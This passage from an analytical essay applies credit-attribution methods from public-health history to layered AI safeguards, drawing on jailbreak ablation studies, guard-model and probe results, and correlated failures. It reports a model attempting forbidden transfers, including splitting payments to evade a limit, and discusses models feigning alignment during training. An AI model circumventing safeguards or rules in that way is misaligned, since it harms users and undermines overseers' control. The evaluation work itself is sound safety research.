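| Addition effects | A 60, B 50 | A 60, B 50 |
| Removal effects | A 30, B 20 | A 15, B 5 |
| Credit if A came first | A 60, B 20 | A 60, B 5 |
| Credit if B came first | A 30, B 50 | A 15, B 50 |
| Average of the two orders | A 45, B 35 | A 37.5, B 27.5 |

Each safeguard, added alone, has the same effect in both cases, so testing them separately cannot reveal the overlap. A developer has to measure both safeguards together.

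### The Shapley value

The last row of the table gives the Shapley value of each safeguard. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced this method in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among several players. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, notes its later use in economics and politics. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. A safeguard's value is the harm it prevents when it is added, averaged over every possible order of introducing the safeguards one at a time.

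Written as a formula, the credit of safeguard *i* in a stack of *n* safeguards is the sum, over every set *S* of the other safeguards, of

[|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *v*(*S*) is the harm that the safeguards in *S* prevent together, and |*S*| is the number of safeguards in *S*. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the safeguards in *S* come before *i*. With two safeguards, this fraction is always one half, so A's value is (60 + 30) / 2 = 45.

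The Shapley value has a strong claim to be the fair way to divide credit. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, state the theorem that it is the only method of division that meets four conditions. The credits always add up to the total harm prevented. Two safeguards that contribute the same to every combination get equal credit. A safeguard that never prevents anything gets none. If a developer calculates credits separately for fraud and for cyberattacks, each safeguard's two credits add up to its credit for both kinds of harm together.

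Dividing credit fairly requires testing every combination of safeguards. Two safeguards need four tests, including one with no safeguards, and each extra safeguard doubles the number. The seventeen technical safeguards in the second *International AI Safety Report* would need 131,072 tests.

The shares also depend on what counts as one safeguard. Suppose the company replaces B with two identical classifiers, each of which stops exactly the harms that B stopped. With 20 harms remaining, A's value falls from 45 to 40 and each classifier gets 20. The same harms occur as before and A works just as well, but A loses credit because three safeguards now share the credit for the 30 harms that any of them would stop.

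This example also shows that a fair division of credit is a poor guide to which safeguard to remove. Each of the identical classifiers has a Shapley value of 20, but the company could switch either one off without allowing any more harm. The Shapley value averages a classifier's effect over the different orders in which the safeguards could have been added, and in many of those orders the other classifier is not yet running. Someone deciding what to remove needs to know the classifier's effect when all the other safeguards are already running.

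The mistake can lead to a wrong decision even without duplicates. In the version with 35 harms, B has a Shapley value of 27.5, but removing it would add only 5 harms. If B blocks so many legitimate medical questions that the company would accept 10 extra harms to be rid of it, the company should remove it, but a manager who used the Shapley value would keep it.

### Clean water and sewers around Boston

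Measures can also depend on each other. Suppose a monitoring system identifies people who misuse a model and a team closes their accounts. If the team can't find the accounts without the system, and the system only passes names to the team, each has an addition effect of zero. If together they prevent 60 harms, each has a removal effect of 60.

Alsan and Goldin found something similar when they studied deaths of children under five in 60 Massachusetts towns and cities between 1880 and 1920. Boston received sewage from towns upstream, so the state required the surrounding towns to join a common sewer system. A separate project brought clean water from protected reservoirs to towns within ten miles of the State House from 1898. The study left out Boston because the city had started these projects itself.

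Towns received the two improvements at different times, mainly for engineering reasons such as distance from the harbour and height above sea level. Quicksand and boulders also delayed some of the pipes unpredictably. These factors were largely unrelated to how many children were about to die in each town.

When Alsan and Goldin ignored sewers, clean water seemed to reduce child mortality by about 13 log points. When they ignored water, sewers seemed to reduce it by about 12. They then allowed the effect of each to depend on whether the town had the other:

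| What the town had | Change in child mortality (log points) |
|---|---|
| Clean water only | +11, statistically indistinguishable from zero |
| Sewers only | −7, statistically indistinguishable from zero |
| Both | −27 |

Together, water and sewers reduced child mortality by about 23 percent. In the towns that received both, this was a third of the total fall, measured in log points. The combination probably worked because microbes from human waste can reach a child in many ways. Sewage can contaminate a water supply, and even if the water is clean, flies can carry microbes from an open drain to a baby's milk. Sewers also need piped water to flush them.

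By these estimates, clean water reduced child mortality by 20 log points in towns that already had sewers and had no visible benefit in towns without them. Most large American cities had sewers before they had filters, so the disputed estimates of filtration's effect measure what clean water adds to sewers, and may be of little use for a city that has neither.

Several checks support the joint effect. The combination reduced deaths from gut diseases more than deaths from lung diseases, and it had no clear effect on tuberculosis or on people over five. Child mortality was not already falling faster in these towns before they got the pipes.

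The evidence that neither measure did much alone is weaker. Fifteen towns got both, but only about four got clean water without ever getting sewers, so the estimate for water alone is imprecise. It also implies that clean water alone raised child mortality, which is hard to believe. The interaction shrinks to almost nothing when Alsan and Goldin measure the effect in deaths per 1,000 children, instead of log points, and give more weight to larger towns. They suggest that small, fast-growing towns benefited most. They also warn against concluding that water or sewers had no benefit alone, because the state was also helping other towns improve their water and sewage disposal during this period.

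### Screening and treatment for breast cancer

Researchers at CISNET, an American network that builds computer models of cancer, have tried to divide credit openly, with far better data than any historian has. In *Analysis of Breast Cancer Mortality in the US*, Caswell-Jin, Sun and colleagues (2024) used four of the network's models to explain the fall in the age-adjusted death rate among women aged 30 to 79, from 48 per 100,000 in 1975 to 27 in 2019.

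The models simulate women who develop cancer, discover it through mammograms or symptoms, receive the treatments of their time and survive or die. The researchers estimated each treatment's benefit from clinical trials and combined it with data on how many women received it. They then simulated eight scenarios, covering every combination of with or without screening, with or without treatment of cancer that has not spread to distant organs (stages I to III), and with or without treatment of cancer that has.

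Breast cancer became more common over the period, so without the three measures the death rate in 2019 would have been 64 per 100,000. The measures prevented 37 of those 64 deaths, or 58 percent, although the recorded rate fell by only 21. Dividing up the recorded fall would therefore leave out more than two fifths of the deaths that screening and treatment prevented.

To calculate shares, Caswell-Jin and colleagues divided the effect of each measure alone by the sum of the three separate effects. On average, treatment of stages I to III received 47 percent of the credit, treatment of cancer that had spread 29 percent and screening 25 percent. The models disagree much more about the shares than about the total:

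| Model | Reduction in deaths | Screening's share | Share of stage I–III treatment | Share of treatment after spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana-Farber | 59% | 33% | 35% | 33% |
| MD Anderson | 55% | 21% | 60% | 19% |
| Stanford | 57% | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| Wisconsin–Harvard | 61% | 21% | 47% | 32% |

All four models reproduce the recorded death rates fairly well, but they do not all divide the credit the same way, so a good fit to the total does not show that a model's division is right. In the Dana-Farber model the three measures contributed about equally, while in the MD Anderson model treatment of stages I to III contributed more than the other two combined.

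How to divide the credit is also a choice. A supplement to the paper compares 127 ways to calculate the shares, and the researchers say that theirs gives results close to the average of the others. That is reassuring about these data, but their method uses only addition effects, so it does not account for overlap. For safeguards A and B, it would give 55 and 45 percent whether 20 or 35 harms got past both.

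The 2024 figures for screening also depend on older treatments that are not on the list. Finding a tumour early saves a life only if doctors then treat it, and "screening alone" in these models means screening together with the surgery and radiation that women already received in 1975. Those treatments are component causes whenever screening saves a life, but they get no credit because they are part of the starting point.

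Screening's share of the credit for the fall in breast cancer deaths has shrunk as treatment has improved. HealthDay's *What's Behind the Steady Decline in Breast Cancer Deaths?* reports that CISNET once credited screening with as much as 65 percent of the reduction between 1975 and 2000. For 2012, according to *Reflecting on 20 years of breast cancer modeling in CISNET*, treatment received 63 percent of the credit, which leaves 37 percent for screening. By 2019 screening's share was 25 percent. Part of the drop comes from adding a third measure, the treatment of advanced cancer, because earlier studies assumed that it made little difference. Caswell-Jin and colleagues say that screening's absolute contribution has stayed about the same, so its smaller share does not mean that mammograms have stopped working.

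The same thing happens across types of cancer. Screening gets 40 percent of the credit for the fall in deaths from the type whose treatment has advanced least, and 19 percent for the type where screening and treatment together have reduced deaths most. Screening's apparent importance depends on what else is available, as Rothman and Greenland would expect.

### Causes behind every measure

Link and Phelan (1995), in *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease*, give another objection to dividing credit among specific measures. People with more money, knowledge, power, prestige and useful friends are usually better placed to get whatever protects health at the time, so food, clean water and medicine tend to reach them first. They call social position a fundamental cause of disease because it affects access to so many measures at once.

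Their main evidence is a prediction that failed. In 1964 the sociologist Charles Kadushin argued that poorer Americans were no longer more likely to become ill, because sanitation and immunisation had removed most of the reasons. Later studies found that the difference between rich and poor had persisted or even grown, but by then it was due to other things, such as smoking, exercise and diet. Before the 1960s there was no evidence that poorer Americans smoked more, but as the dangers became known, better-off people were more likely to quit or never start.

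If Link and Phelan are right, blocking one way that poverty leads to disease will not end the connection for long, because richer people will make better use of the next discovery. Their argument keeps part of McKeown's view, that social conditions matter more than any single medical advance, but not his claim about food. AI companies might differ in a similar way. One with plenty of money and skilled staff can build better classifiers, hire more reviewers and respond faster to new attacks. Someone comparing companies could easily credit the classifiers with a reduction in harm that came from all of the company's spending.

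A cause this broad is almost impossible to test against a specific intervention. Phelan, Link and Tehranifar, in *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Health Inequalities*, write that these resources protect health whatever the mechanism at any given time. If a vaccine eliminated a disease among rich and poor alike and the gap in overall health remained, the theory would have predicted it. If the gap narrowed, a defender could reply that a new mechanism had yet to appear. Neither result would show whether the next million dollars should go to vaccines or to reducing poverty.

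Freese and Lutfey are sympathetic to the theory, but in *Fundamental Causality* they think it stretches the word "resources" too far. More educated Americans are more likely to wear seat belts, for example, even though the law requires every car to have them and nearly everyone knows they save lives. Saying that people of higher status can better "harness the benefit" of a new measure may mean only that they benefit more. Freese and Lutfey also cite the economist Angus Deaton, who called socioeconomic status useless for thinking about policy because it lumps together income, education and occupation.

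The theory does predict that the gap between rich and poor should widen when an effective new treatment arrives, and that it should be small for diseases nobody knows how to prevent or treat. But these predictions are about which groups die earlier, whereas the dispute over mortality is about why deaths fell for almost everyone. If the death rate fell by three quarters among both rich and poor, the poor could still be twice as likely to die. Link and Phelan's evidence explains why that ratio persists, but it does not show that social conditions caused the fall.

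### Choosing without shares

People who allocate budgets can accept most of these arguments and still need to know what an extra dollar would achieve. This is a marginal effect, the change in harm from a small change in one measure while the others stay the same. Rothman and Greenland themselves point out that we can prevent disease without identifying all its component causes. The farmer whose susceptible chickens have yellow legs can switch them to white corn without knowing what percentage of the colour is genetic.

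In the version of the example where 20 harms get past both safeguards, A lets through 40 percent of harms and B lets through 50 percent. If the company improved A so that it let through only 30 percent, 15 harms would remain (100 × 0.3 × 0.5). If it instead improved B so that it let through 40 percent, 16 would remain. The first improvement prevents 5 harms and the second prevents 4, so at the same price the company should improve A. If improving A costs twice as much, improving B is the better use of money. The company can make this choice without using the Shapley values of 45 and 35.

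Marginal effects are also often easier to estimate. Calculating a Shapley value would require testing a model without any safeguards, whereas estimating a marginal effect requires testing only the current stack and one change to it. The CISNET researchers' eight histories already contain marginal effects. For example, the difference between deaths with all three measures and deaths with only the two kinds of treatment is the effect of removing screening. A government would need to know this figure before cutting a screening programme, and the headline share of 25 percent does not provide it.

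Link and Phelan add a useful rule that spending decisions should count every disease a programme affects. A programme with a modest effect on many diseases may save more lives than one with a large effect on a single disease. Applying the rule requires measuring the effect on each disease, but not deciding what caused the past fall in mortality.

A marginal effect holds only for the combination of safeguards in which it was measured. In the version with 35 harms, removing A alone would allow 15 more and removing B alone would allow 5 more. Removing both would allow 65 more, rather than the sum of 20, because removing A allows 60 more harms once B is gone.

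## What removing safeguards one at a time can show

A developer can measure a removal effect directly by switching off one safeguard, resending the same requests and counting how many more harmful answers get through. Historians of mortality never had a test like this, which machine-learning researchers call an ablation.

In a removal test, the developer can keep everything except the safeguard the same between the two runs, so it does not have to assume that an old trend would have continued or that another city is a fair comparison. The result still depends on how attackers behave. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) reports tests on 100 kinds of harmful request. A layered defence cut the number of successful attacks from 33 to 11 when the attacks were fixed in advance, and from 72 to 48 when attackers could adapt. It stopped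 about as many attacks in both tests (22 and 24), but this was two thirds of the attacks that succeeded without it in the fixed test and only one third in the adaptive one. A company that ran only the fixed test might therefore greatly underestimate how many attacks would succeed.

The same paper measured how often this protection led to refusals of ordinary users' harmless requests. For each extra percentage point of harmless requests refused, a simple reminder to the model reduced attack success by 11.7 points, while the layered defence reduced it by only 2.9. The layered defence stopped the most attacks, but it also caused the most extra refusals for each attack it stopped.

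### When another safeguard takes over

Removing a safeguard shows little if another one catches the same harm. Sohail and Haider found this in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026), when they tested an AI assistant that carries out tasks in business software. Their safety layer limits the assistant to permitted actions, checks the details and asks the user to confirm sensitive changes. With the layer on, the assistant completed 23 of 25 test tasks and did nothing unsafe.

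Sohail and Haider then disabled parts of the layer. The business software's own checks still stopped most violations, but the assistant changed the wrong record twice. In both cases the user had permission to make the change and the instruction was in the correct format, so the remaining checks did not block it. The test therefore showed that the layer had been preventing changes to the wrong record that the other checks could not catch. The rest of the layer may still be needed in software with weaker checks, where it could be the only protection. The test was small, and the people who built the system ran it.

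Removing the safeguards also made the assistant less useful. It completed only 17 of the 25 tasks, partly because it no longer received specific error messages that helped it correct its mistakes. A removal test should therefore count completed tasks as well as harms.

### Testing combinations

A developer has to remove safeguards together to find the ones that back each other up. A full factorial design, which tests every combination of safeguards, measures every addition effect, removal effect and interaction, but it needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> tests for *n* safeguards, or 128 for seven.

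A developer who only wants to know which safeguards it can safely remove needs fewer tests. With seven safeguards, it could test the full stack once, then without each safeguard, then without each of the 21 pairs, for 29 tests in all. These tests would reveal any pair in which each safeguard makes up for the loss of the other. They could miss three safeguards that all stop the same harm, because removing any two would leave the third in place.

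A fractional factorial design also saves tests by using only a carefully chosen part of the 128 combinations. Sixteen tests are enough to estimate the average effect of each of seven safeguards without confusing it with an interaction between two others. For the seventeen technical safeguards in the second *International AI Safety Report*, 64 tests would be enough, instead of 131,072. Such designs rely on interactions among three or more safeguards being small. They also cannot fully separate one pair's interaction from another's.

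Using too few tests can produce badly wrong answers. Suppose safeguards A and B work as in the earlier example, where 100 harms occur with neither, 40 with A, 50 with B and 20 with both. Safeguard C does nothing at all. To save money, the company tests only four of the eight combinations:

| Safeguards running | Harms |
|---|---|
| A only | 40 |
| B only | 50 |
| C only | 100 |
| A, B and C | 20 |

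The two tests with C average 60 harms and the two without it average 45, so C seems to cause 15 harms. If the company had run the other four combinations instead, C would have seemed to prevent 15. The error comes from the interaction between A and B, which the company cannot distinguish from an effect of C using only these four tests. Calculating in log points would remove the error here, because A and B do not interact on that scale. But if 35 harms got past both A and B instead of 20, C would still seem to raise harm by 28 log points.

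The usual summary of a full factorial test is a safeguard's average effect over all combinations. Like the Shapley value, this average is a poor guide to which safeguards to remove, because it includes many combinations that no company would deploy.

### What exactly is being removed

Safeguards often pass information to one another, so switching one off can weaken another that is still running. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary studied this with *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety system for small language models. The system checks each request, decides how to handle it, gathers documents as evidence and checks the answer before release. In one experiment, they kept all four stages running but stopped the final check from seeing the evidence. The share of correct decisions about whether to release an answer fell from 96.0 to 69.5 percent.

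If a company removed the evidence stage entirely, the stage's removal effect would include this damage to the final check. That figure is right for a company that plans to do without the stage, but it would mislead one that plans to replace the stage with another source of evidence. The accuracy figure treats releasing a bad answer and blocking a good one as equal mistakes, so we can't tell from accuracy alone how much harm the missing evidence would allow.

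Removing an added safeguard can also show that it contributed nothing to a result that seemed to depend on it. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) examines AI assistants for biology, where the same knowledge can serve research or help someone cause harm. Two of its systems, each a commercial Opus model with an added controller, seemed good at telling hazardous requests from legitimate ones. When the researchers measured the provider's part separately, it accounted for 55.3 points of the score, and the two controllers accounted for −4.3 and 0.

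A safeguard can also reduce one risk and increase another. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *From Defender to Devil?*, looked for such side effects in 14 models and 12 defences, and classed the interactions as conflict, synergy or neutral. A removal test that counts only the harm a safeguard was built to prevent would miss these side effects.

### Three meanings of failing together

Safeguards add most to each other when they fail on different requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that companies are often advised to layer safeguards, yet nobody had measured whether any pair met this condition. Part of the difficulty is that "failing together" can mean three different things:

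| Quantity | How to measure it | What it tells a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability by behaviour | Attack each safeguard separately and see whether the same kinds of harmful request succeed | Whether an attacker who can change the wording can get the same help past both |
| Joint failure on the same input | Give both safeguards exactly the same prompt | Whether one prompt gets past both |
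| Success against the assembled stack | Attack the whole system at once | What the company actually faces |

These quantities can differ a great deal. An attacker might get instructions for the same crime past each of two safeguards, using a different prompt for each. If each safeguard would have blocked the prompt that got past the other, both fail on the same behaviour but not on the same input. The safeguards may behave differently again when stacked, because one can change the text that the next receives.

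For joint failure on the same input there is an exact formula. If two safeguards let through shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of attacks, the share that gets past both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Here *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the safeguards always fail together. In both versions of the earlier example, safeguard A lets through 40 percent of attacks and B lets through 50 percent. In one version the correlation is 0, so 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent of attacks get past both. In the other it is 0.6, so the second term adds 0.6 × √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 15 percentage points, and roughly 35 percent get past both.

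### Seven safeguards and two attackers

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three quantities for seven safeguards. They used 100 harmful requests and two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b, though most of the detailed results are from Vicuna. An automated attacker adapted to each safeguard, and the researchers repeated every attack three times. They then tried a different kind of automated attacker, limited to about 24 attempts per request instead of 720.

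The next table shows the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtained harmful output, with each safeguard running alone on Vicuna. The last column shows the share of 100 harmless requests that went unanswered.

| Safeguard | What it does | High-budget attacker | Low-budget attacker | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Guard model | Checks requests and answers against a safety policy | 3% | 19% | 26% |
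| Perturbation aggregator | Compares answers to several slightly altered copies of a request | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Likelihood filter | Flags text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | Looks for signs of harm midway through the model's internal processing | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Token-anomaly test | Flags unusual strings of text | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Looks for the same signs at an earlier point | 75% | 21% | 15% |
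| Refusal prompt | Gives the model a standing instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection against the high-budget attacker. The aggregator helped a little, and the other five safeguards had no detectable effect. But the guard model let through more than six times as many attacks from the low-budget attacker, which made only a thirtieth as many attempts. Greater effort cannot explain this difference, so the guard model must have been weaker against that kind of attack.

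The refusal prompt showed the opposite pattern. It made no difference against the high-budget attacker, but the low-budget attacker's success rate was lowest of all with it. Perhaps it mostly increases the number of attempts an attacker needs, which would matter little to someone who can make hundreds. A company that tested only the high-budget attacker would keep the guard model and drop the refusal prompt, while testing only the low-budget one would lead it to do the reverse.

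*Shared vulnerability.* When the high-budget attacker attacked each safeguard separately, the correlation between failures ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 for the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model. This is not strong evidence that the safeguards have common weaknesses, because the correlation averaged 0.62 when the researchers ran the same attack twice with no safeguard at all. Only five pairs exceeded that average, by at most 0.03, and the three estimates behind it differed by up to 0.09.

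No pair of safeguards had failures that were measurably more strongly correlated than those of two runs with no defence. Much of the correlation arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguard is used. Adjusting for this removed 71 percent of the average correlation. The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations of 0.11 or less, but mainly because the guard model blocked almost everything, which left few failures to compare.

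This finding is weak evidence about whether two safeguards that each stop many attacks would miss the same ones, because five of the seven safeguards had almost no effect on the attacker. Comparing two of those five was much like comparing two runs with no defence.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then gave all seven safeguards the same 800 attack prompts. The guard model blocked 786, but the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none and passed on whatever the model answered. Their results therefore had a correlation of exactly 1, which would normally mean that they share every weakness. Developers should include a run with no safeguards in any such comparison, because otherwise two safeguards that do nothing can look like two that fail in the same way.

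*The assembled stack.* The most useful results for attribution come from the high-budget attacks on the combined safeguards:

| Safeguards running | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model only | 3% | 26% |
| The other six | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

The guard model has an addition effect of 71 points and a removal effect of 55. The other six safeguards together have an addition effect of 17 points, but removing them from the full stack raises attack success by only about 1 point, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On this evidence, a company could switch off those six and avoid most of its refusals of harmless requests, with little loss of protection. But the guard model did much worse against the low-budget attacker than the high-budget one, so the company would need to repeat the removal test with the low-budget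 attacker before switching off the other six.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also checked whether tests of single safeguards could predict how a stack would perform. They predicted that a request would get through if the attacker had got it past each safeguard separately. For the six safeguards without the guard model, they predicted that 47 percent of requests would get through, but 57 percent did. For four pairs of safeguards, the predictions were 7 to 9 percentage points too low. They attribute such gaps to interactions between safeguards.

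Chance could explain most of the gap for the pairs. An attack succeeds partly by luck, and this prediction counts a request as dangerous only if the attack succeeded in every separate test. Suppose we treat two runs with no safeguards as tests of two layers. Each run has a 74 percent success rate and their correlation is 0.62, so the formula gives a combined success rate of 67 percent. That is 7 points below the actual rate, even though there are no safeguards to interact.

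Chance cannot easily explain the refusals of harmless requests. Tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 of the 100 harmless requests between them. The full stack refused those 60 and another 23 that no safeguard had refused alone, with the same result in all three repetitions. The refusal prompt and the aggregator probably caused the extra refusals together, since both change how the model answers. On a separate set of 400 harmless requests, the full stack refused 398.

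### Small models and strong safeguards

Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b date from 2023 and are far smaller than the models large companies now deploy. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose Vicuna because its safety training is weak. They needed safeguards to fail fairly often, since nobody can measure whether two safeguards fail together when failures are very rare.

Llama-2 refuses much more readily, and several measurements were of little use on it. With no added safeguards, attacks succeeded only 15 percent of the time. The three pairs of repeat runs had correlations of 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17, too unstable to serve as a baseline. The full stack stopped all 300 attacks but also refused every harmless request, so it would be useless to a company, and its results don't show which safeguard matters.

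Stronger commercial systems will probably make this problem worse, because testers may need an enormous number of attacks to see enough failures. Testing each safeguard alone and the model with none took about 1.7 million attempts by the high-budget attacker. At the same rate, testing all 128 combinations would take nearly 28 million. The study also covered only single exchanges, but real misuse can span many conversations. Its percentages are therefore poor guides to current products, though its controls, such as repeating the attack with no safeguards, would be useful in testing any system.

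A human reader agreed with the automated grader about whether an attack had succeeded on 79 percent of a sample of responses that the grader had scored consistently. This level of disagreement could not explain the gap between 3 and 74 percent for the guard model, but it makes small differences between the other safeguards doubtful.

### Blocked attempts and prevented harm

Companies can easily count how many attempts a safeguard blocks, but a block prevents harm only if the attempt would otherwise have succeeded. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, or 64 percent. Yet outcomes were almost the same as with no safeguard, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. If engineers raised the probe's block rate to 80 percent by catching more prompts that would fail without it, the system would be no safer.

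An outer barrier can also hide how a model would behave without it. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Yu, Carroll and Bentley gave models a simulated banking tool and told them not to transfer more than $1,000 at once or split a payment to get round the limit. Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rules when it could only reply in text, but it often tried to break them when it could use the tool, even though nobody had told it to.

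In one group of scenarios, which required some arithmetic, the model attempted a forbidden transfer 82 percent of the time while an external barrier blocked such transfers. With the barrier off, it completed a forbidden transfer 41 percent of the time. The barrier was designed to stop all forbidden transfers, and the 41 percent comes from separate runs without it, so the two figures do not show that the barrier stopped half of the violations.

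The barrier's removal effect is therefore 41 points, half of what the number of blocked attempts would suggest. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to violations that the environment suppressed, but this explanation does not fit, since they had turned enforcement off when they measured the 41 percent. The model may have acted differently in the two settings. In their example, it tried to send $2,000 at once with the barrier on, but made two transfers of $1,000 with it off. This is puzzling, because they also say the model received the same information in both settings. The exact figures deserve little weight, especially as they come from one model and one kind of task.

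The problem does not depend on those figures. If a company looked only at completed transfers while the barrier was on, it would see no violations and might conclude that the model's safety training was working. It could remove that training and still see no change, because the barrier would stop the extra attempts too. If the company recorded attempts at each layer, it would see the increase before the barrier failed. To learn how much harm the barrier prevents, it would also have to switch the barrier off, preferably in a simulation like this one, where no real money can move.

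### Layering and shared failures

The case for layering safeguards depends on how independently they fail. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques, each with a 10 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the techniques always fail under the same conditions, all ten fail together 10 percent of the time, and nine of them add nothing.

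Dung and Mai argue that real techniques may be closer to the second case than developers hope. They compared seven ways of making AI systems safe through training or design, and asked which of seven conditions could make each one fail. Three of them fit easily into current training: learning from human ratings, learning from another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. For example, each could fail if a model learned early in training to pretend it shared its developers' goals, or if judging an answer were no easier than producing one.

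Other combinations look better, such as representation engineering with AI debate. Representation engineering, which finds and changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, is vulnerable to only two of the seven conditions, one of which is early deception. AI debate, in which two systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, is meant to expose deception but has several other weaknesses. Together they would leave only one condition clearly uncovered, which is that a model may behave well in training but dangerously in new situations. It is not yet known whether debate works in practice or can be combined with current training methods.

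This analysis is a reason to look for shared failures, but it cannot show how common they are, because it lists conditions without estimating how likely each one is or how often a technique would fail under it. Two techniques could share five unlikely failure conditions and still fail at different times. Dung and Mai call their work exploratory. They left out monitoring and other controls outside the model, which they consider promising partly because these differ from training methods.

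The experiments on Vicuna neither confirm nor refute their argument. Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected safeguards to share failures because they all protect the same model, but their results did not require that explanation. Differences in how easily the model answered each request accounted for much of the pattern. The reason for a correlation makes no difference to the company's remaining risk, though. If two safeguards both fail on the requests that are easiest to get answered, those requests get through, even if the safeguards work in different ways.

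Correlation matters most when individual safeguards are strong. Suppose a company's current safeguard lets through 10 percent of attacks, and the company can add one of two others. The stronger candidate also lets through 10 percent, but its failures have a correlation of 0.6 with the current safeguard's. The weaker one lets through 20 percent, and its failures are uncorrelated with the current safeguard's. By the formula, 6.4 percent of attacks would get past both safeguards if the company added the stronger candidate, but only 2 percent if it added the weaker one. If the company tested each candidate separately, it would choose the wrong one, so it should test both on the attacks that its current safeguard misses.

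## Whether AI harms are counted well enough

In a removal test, researchers can count every successful attack because they run the attacks themselves. Outside the laboratory, someone has to notice a harm, connect it with AI and report it. If these steps are done badly, no method of assigning credit to safeguards can correct the result. In Cutler and Miller's study of American cities, errors in the counts of infant deaths nearly tripled the apparent effect of clean water on infants. Those counts came from official death records, which are far better than any record of AI harm.

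### Death registers and incident databases

British law required someone to report every death, from 1837 in England and Wales and from 1855 in Scotland. *'A confession of ignorance'* describes how a relative or neighbour gave the local registrar the dead person's age, sex and cause of death, usually with a doctor's certificate, and clerks in a central office added up the results. Few deaths went unrecorded. The recorded causes were less reliable, because autopsies were rare and a doctor whose patient had died of puerperal fever might report a less embarrassing cause. But a wrong cause did not change the total, so we can be confident that the death rate fell even if we distrust every Victorian diagnosis.

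AI harm has no total comparable to the count of deaths. The best-known public count comes from the AI Incident Database, whose editors review submitted cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, gives 233 incidents for 2024, 56.4 percent more than the year before, which implies 149 for 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 for 2025, a further rise of 55 percent.

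Submissions to the database are voluntary, and its coverage favours English-language media and prominent incidents. Editors also keep adding cases to past years (Our World in Data, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, 2025), so the total for a recent year may still rise. The OECD's monitor, which collects incidents automatically from news in many languages, averaged 326 a month in the half-year to January 2026, about eleven times the database's monthly rate for 2025.

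Stanford HAI points out that both sources show a sharp increase. Their agreement is weaker evidence that harm is rising than it seems, because both depend heavily on the press. If journalists became more interested in AI, both counts would rise even if harm stayed the same.

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, call the database's figures severe underestimates, partly because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about incidents. An undercount can still show the trend accurately if the database catches a constant share of incidents. If it always caught 1 percent, for example, a 55 percent rise in the count would mean a 55 percent rise in incidents. But nobody knows whether the share has stayed the same.

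Other records of AI harm have different gaps:

| Record | How a harm gets into it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Death register | The law requires a report | Very little, though the cause may be wrong |
| Public incident database | Someone publicises the harm and an editor accepts it | Private harms and places the press covers poorly |
| Developer's misuse report | The company detects the misuse and chooses to publish it | Undetected misuse and misuse of other companies' models |
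| Police and hotline figures | A victim or witness reports it | Harms that people do not recognise, and the part AI played |
| Test scores | A tester provokes the behaviour | Whether anyone outside the test came to harm |

Fraud shows why police figures are difficult to use. In 2025, scammers used AI-generated videos to convince fans of the Chinese actor Jin Dong that they were talking to him. One woman nearly divorced her husband over the supposed relationship. Victims who still believe the videos have no reason to go to the police, and when victims do report the fraud, police may not record that AI was involved. If police later started asking about deepfakes, AI-enabled fraud would appear to rise sharply.

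### Users, conversations and attempts

Cutler and Miller's critics argued about the population of Detroit, but everyone agreed that deaths should be divided by population. AI harm has no equally obvious denominator.

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, says that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. With 362 incidents in 2025, that is one incident for about every 2 million weekly users. The rate for 2023 would have been the same if 288 million people had used such systems weekly then. The real number was very probably lower, which would mean that incidents per user fell from 2023 to 2025 while the number of incidents more than doubled.

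Even this comparison is doubtful because the two figures cover different things. The database includes American prisons' use of AI to monitor calls by inmates, who were not users of the AI.

A single company could avoid that mismatch and still choose among several denominators. Suppose its records show the following:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harms | 100 | 150 | +50% |
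| Users | 10 million | 20 million | +100% |
| Conversations | 200 million | 600 million | +200% |
| Attempts at serious misuse | 1,000 | 1,200 | +20% |
| Harms per million users | 10 | 7.5 | −25% |
| Harms per million conversations | 0.5 | 0.25 | −50% |
| Harms per 100 attempts | 10 | 12.5 | +25% |

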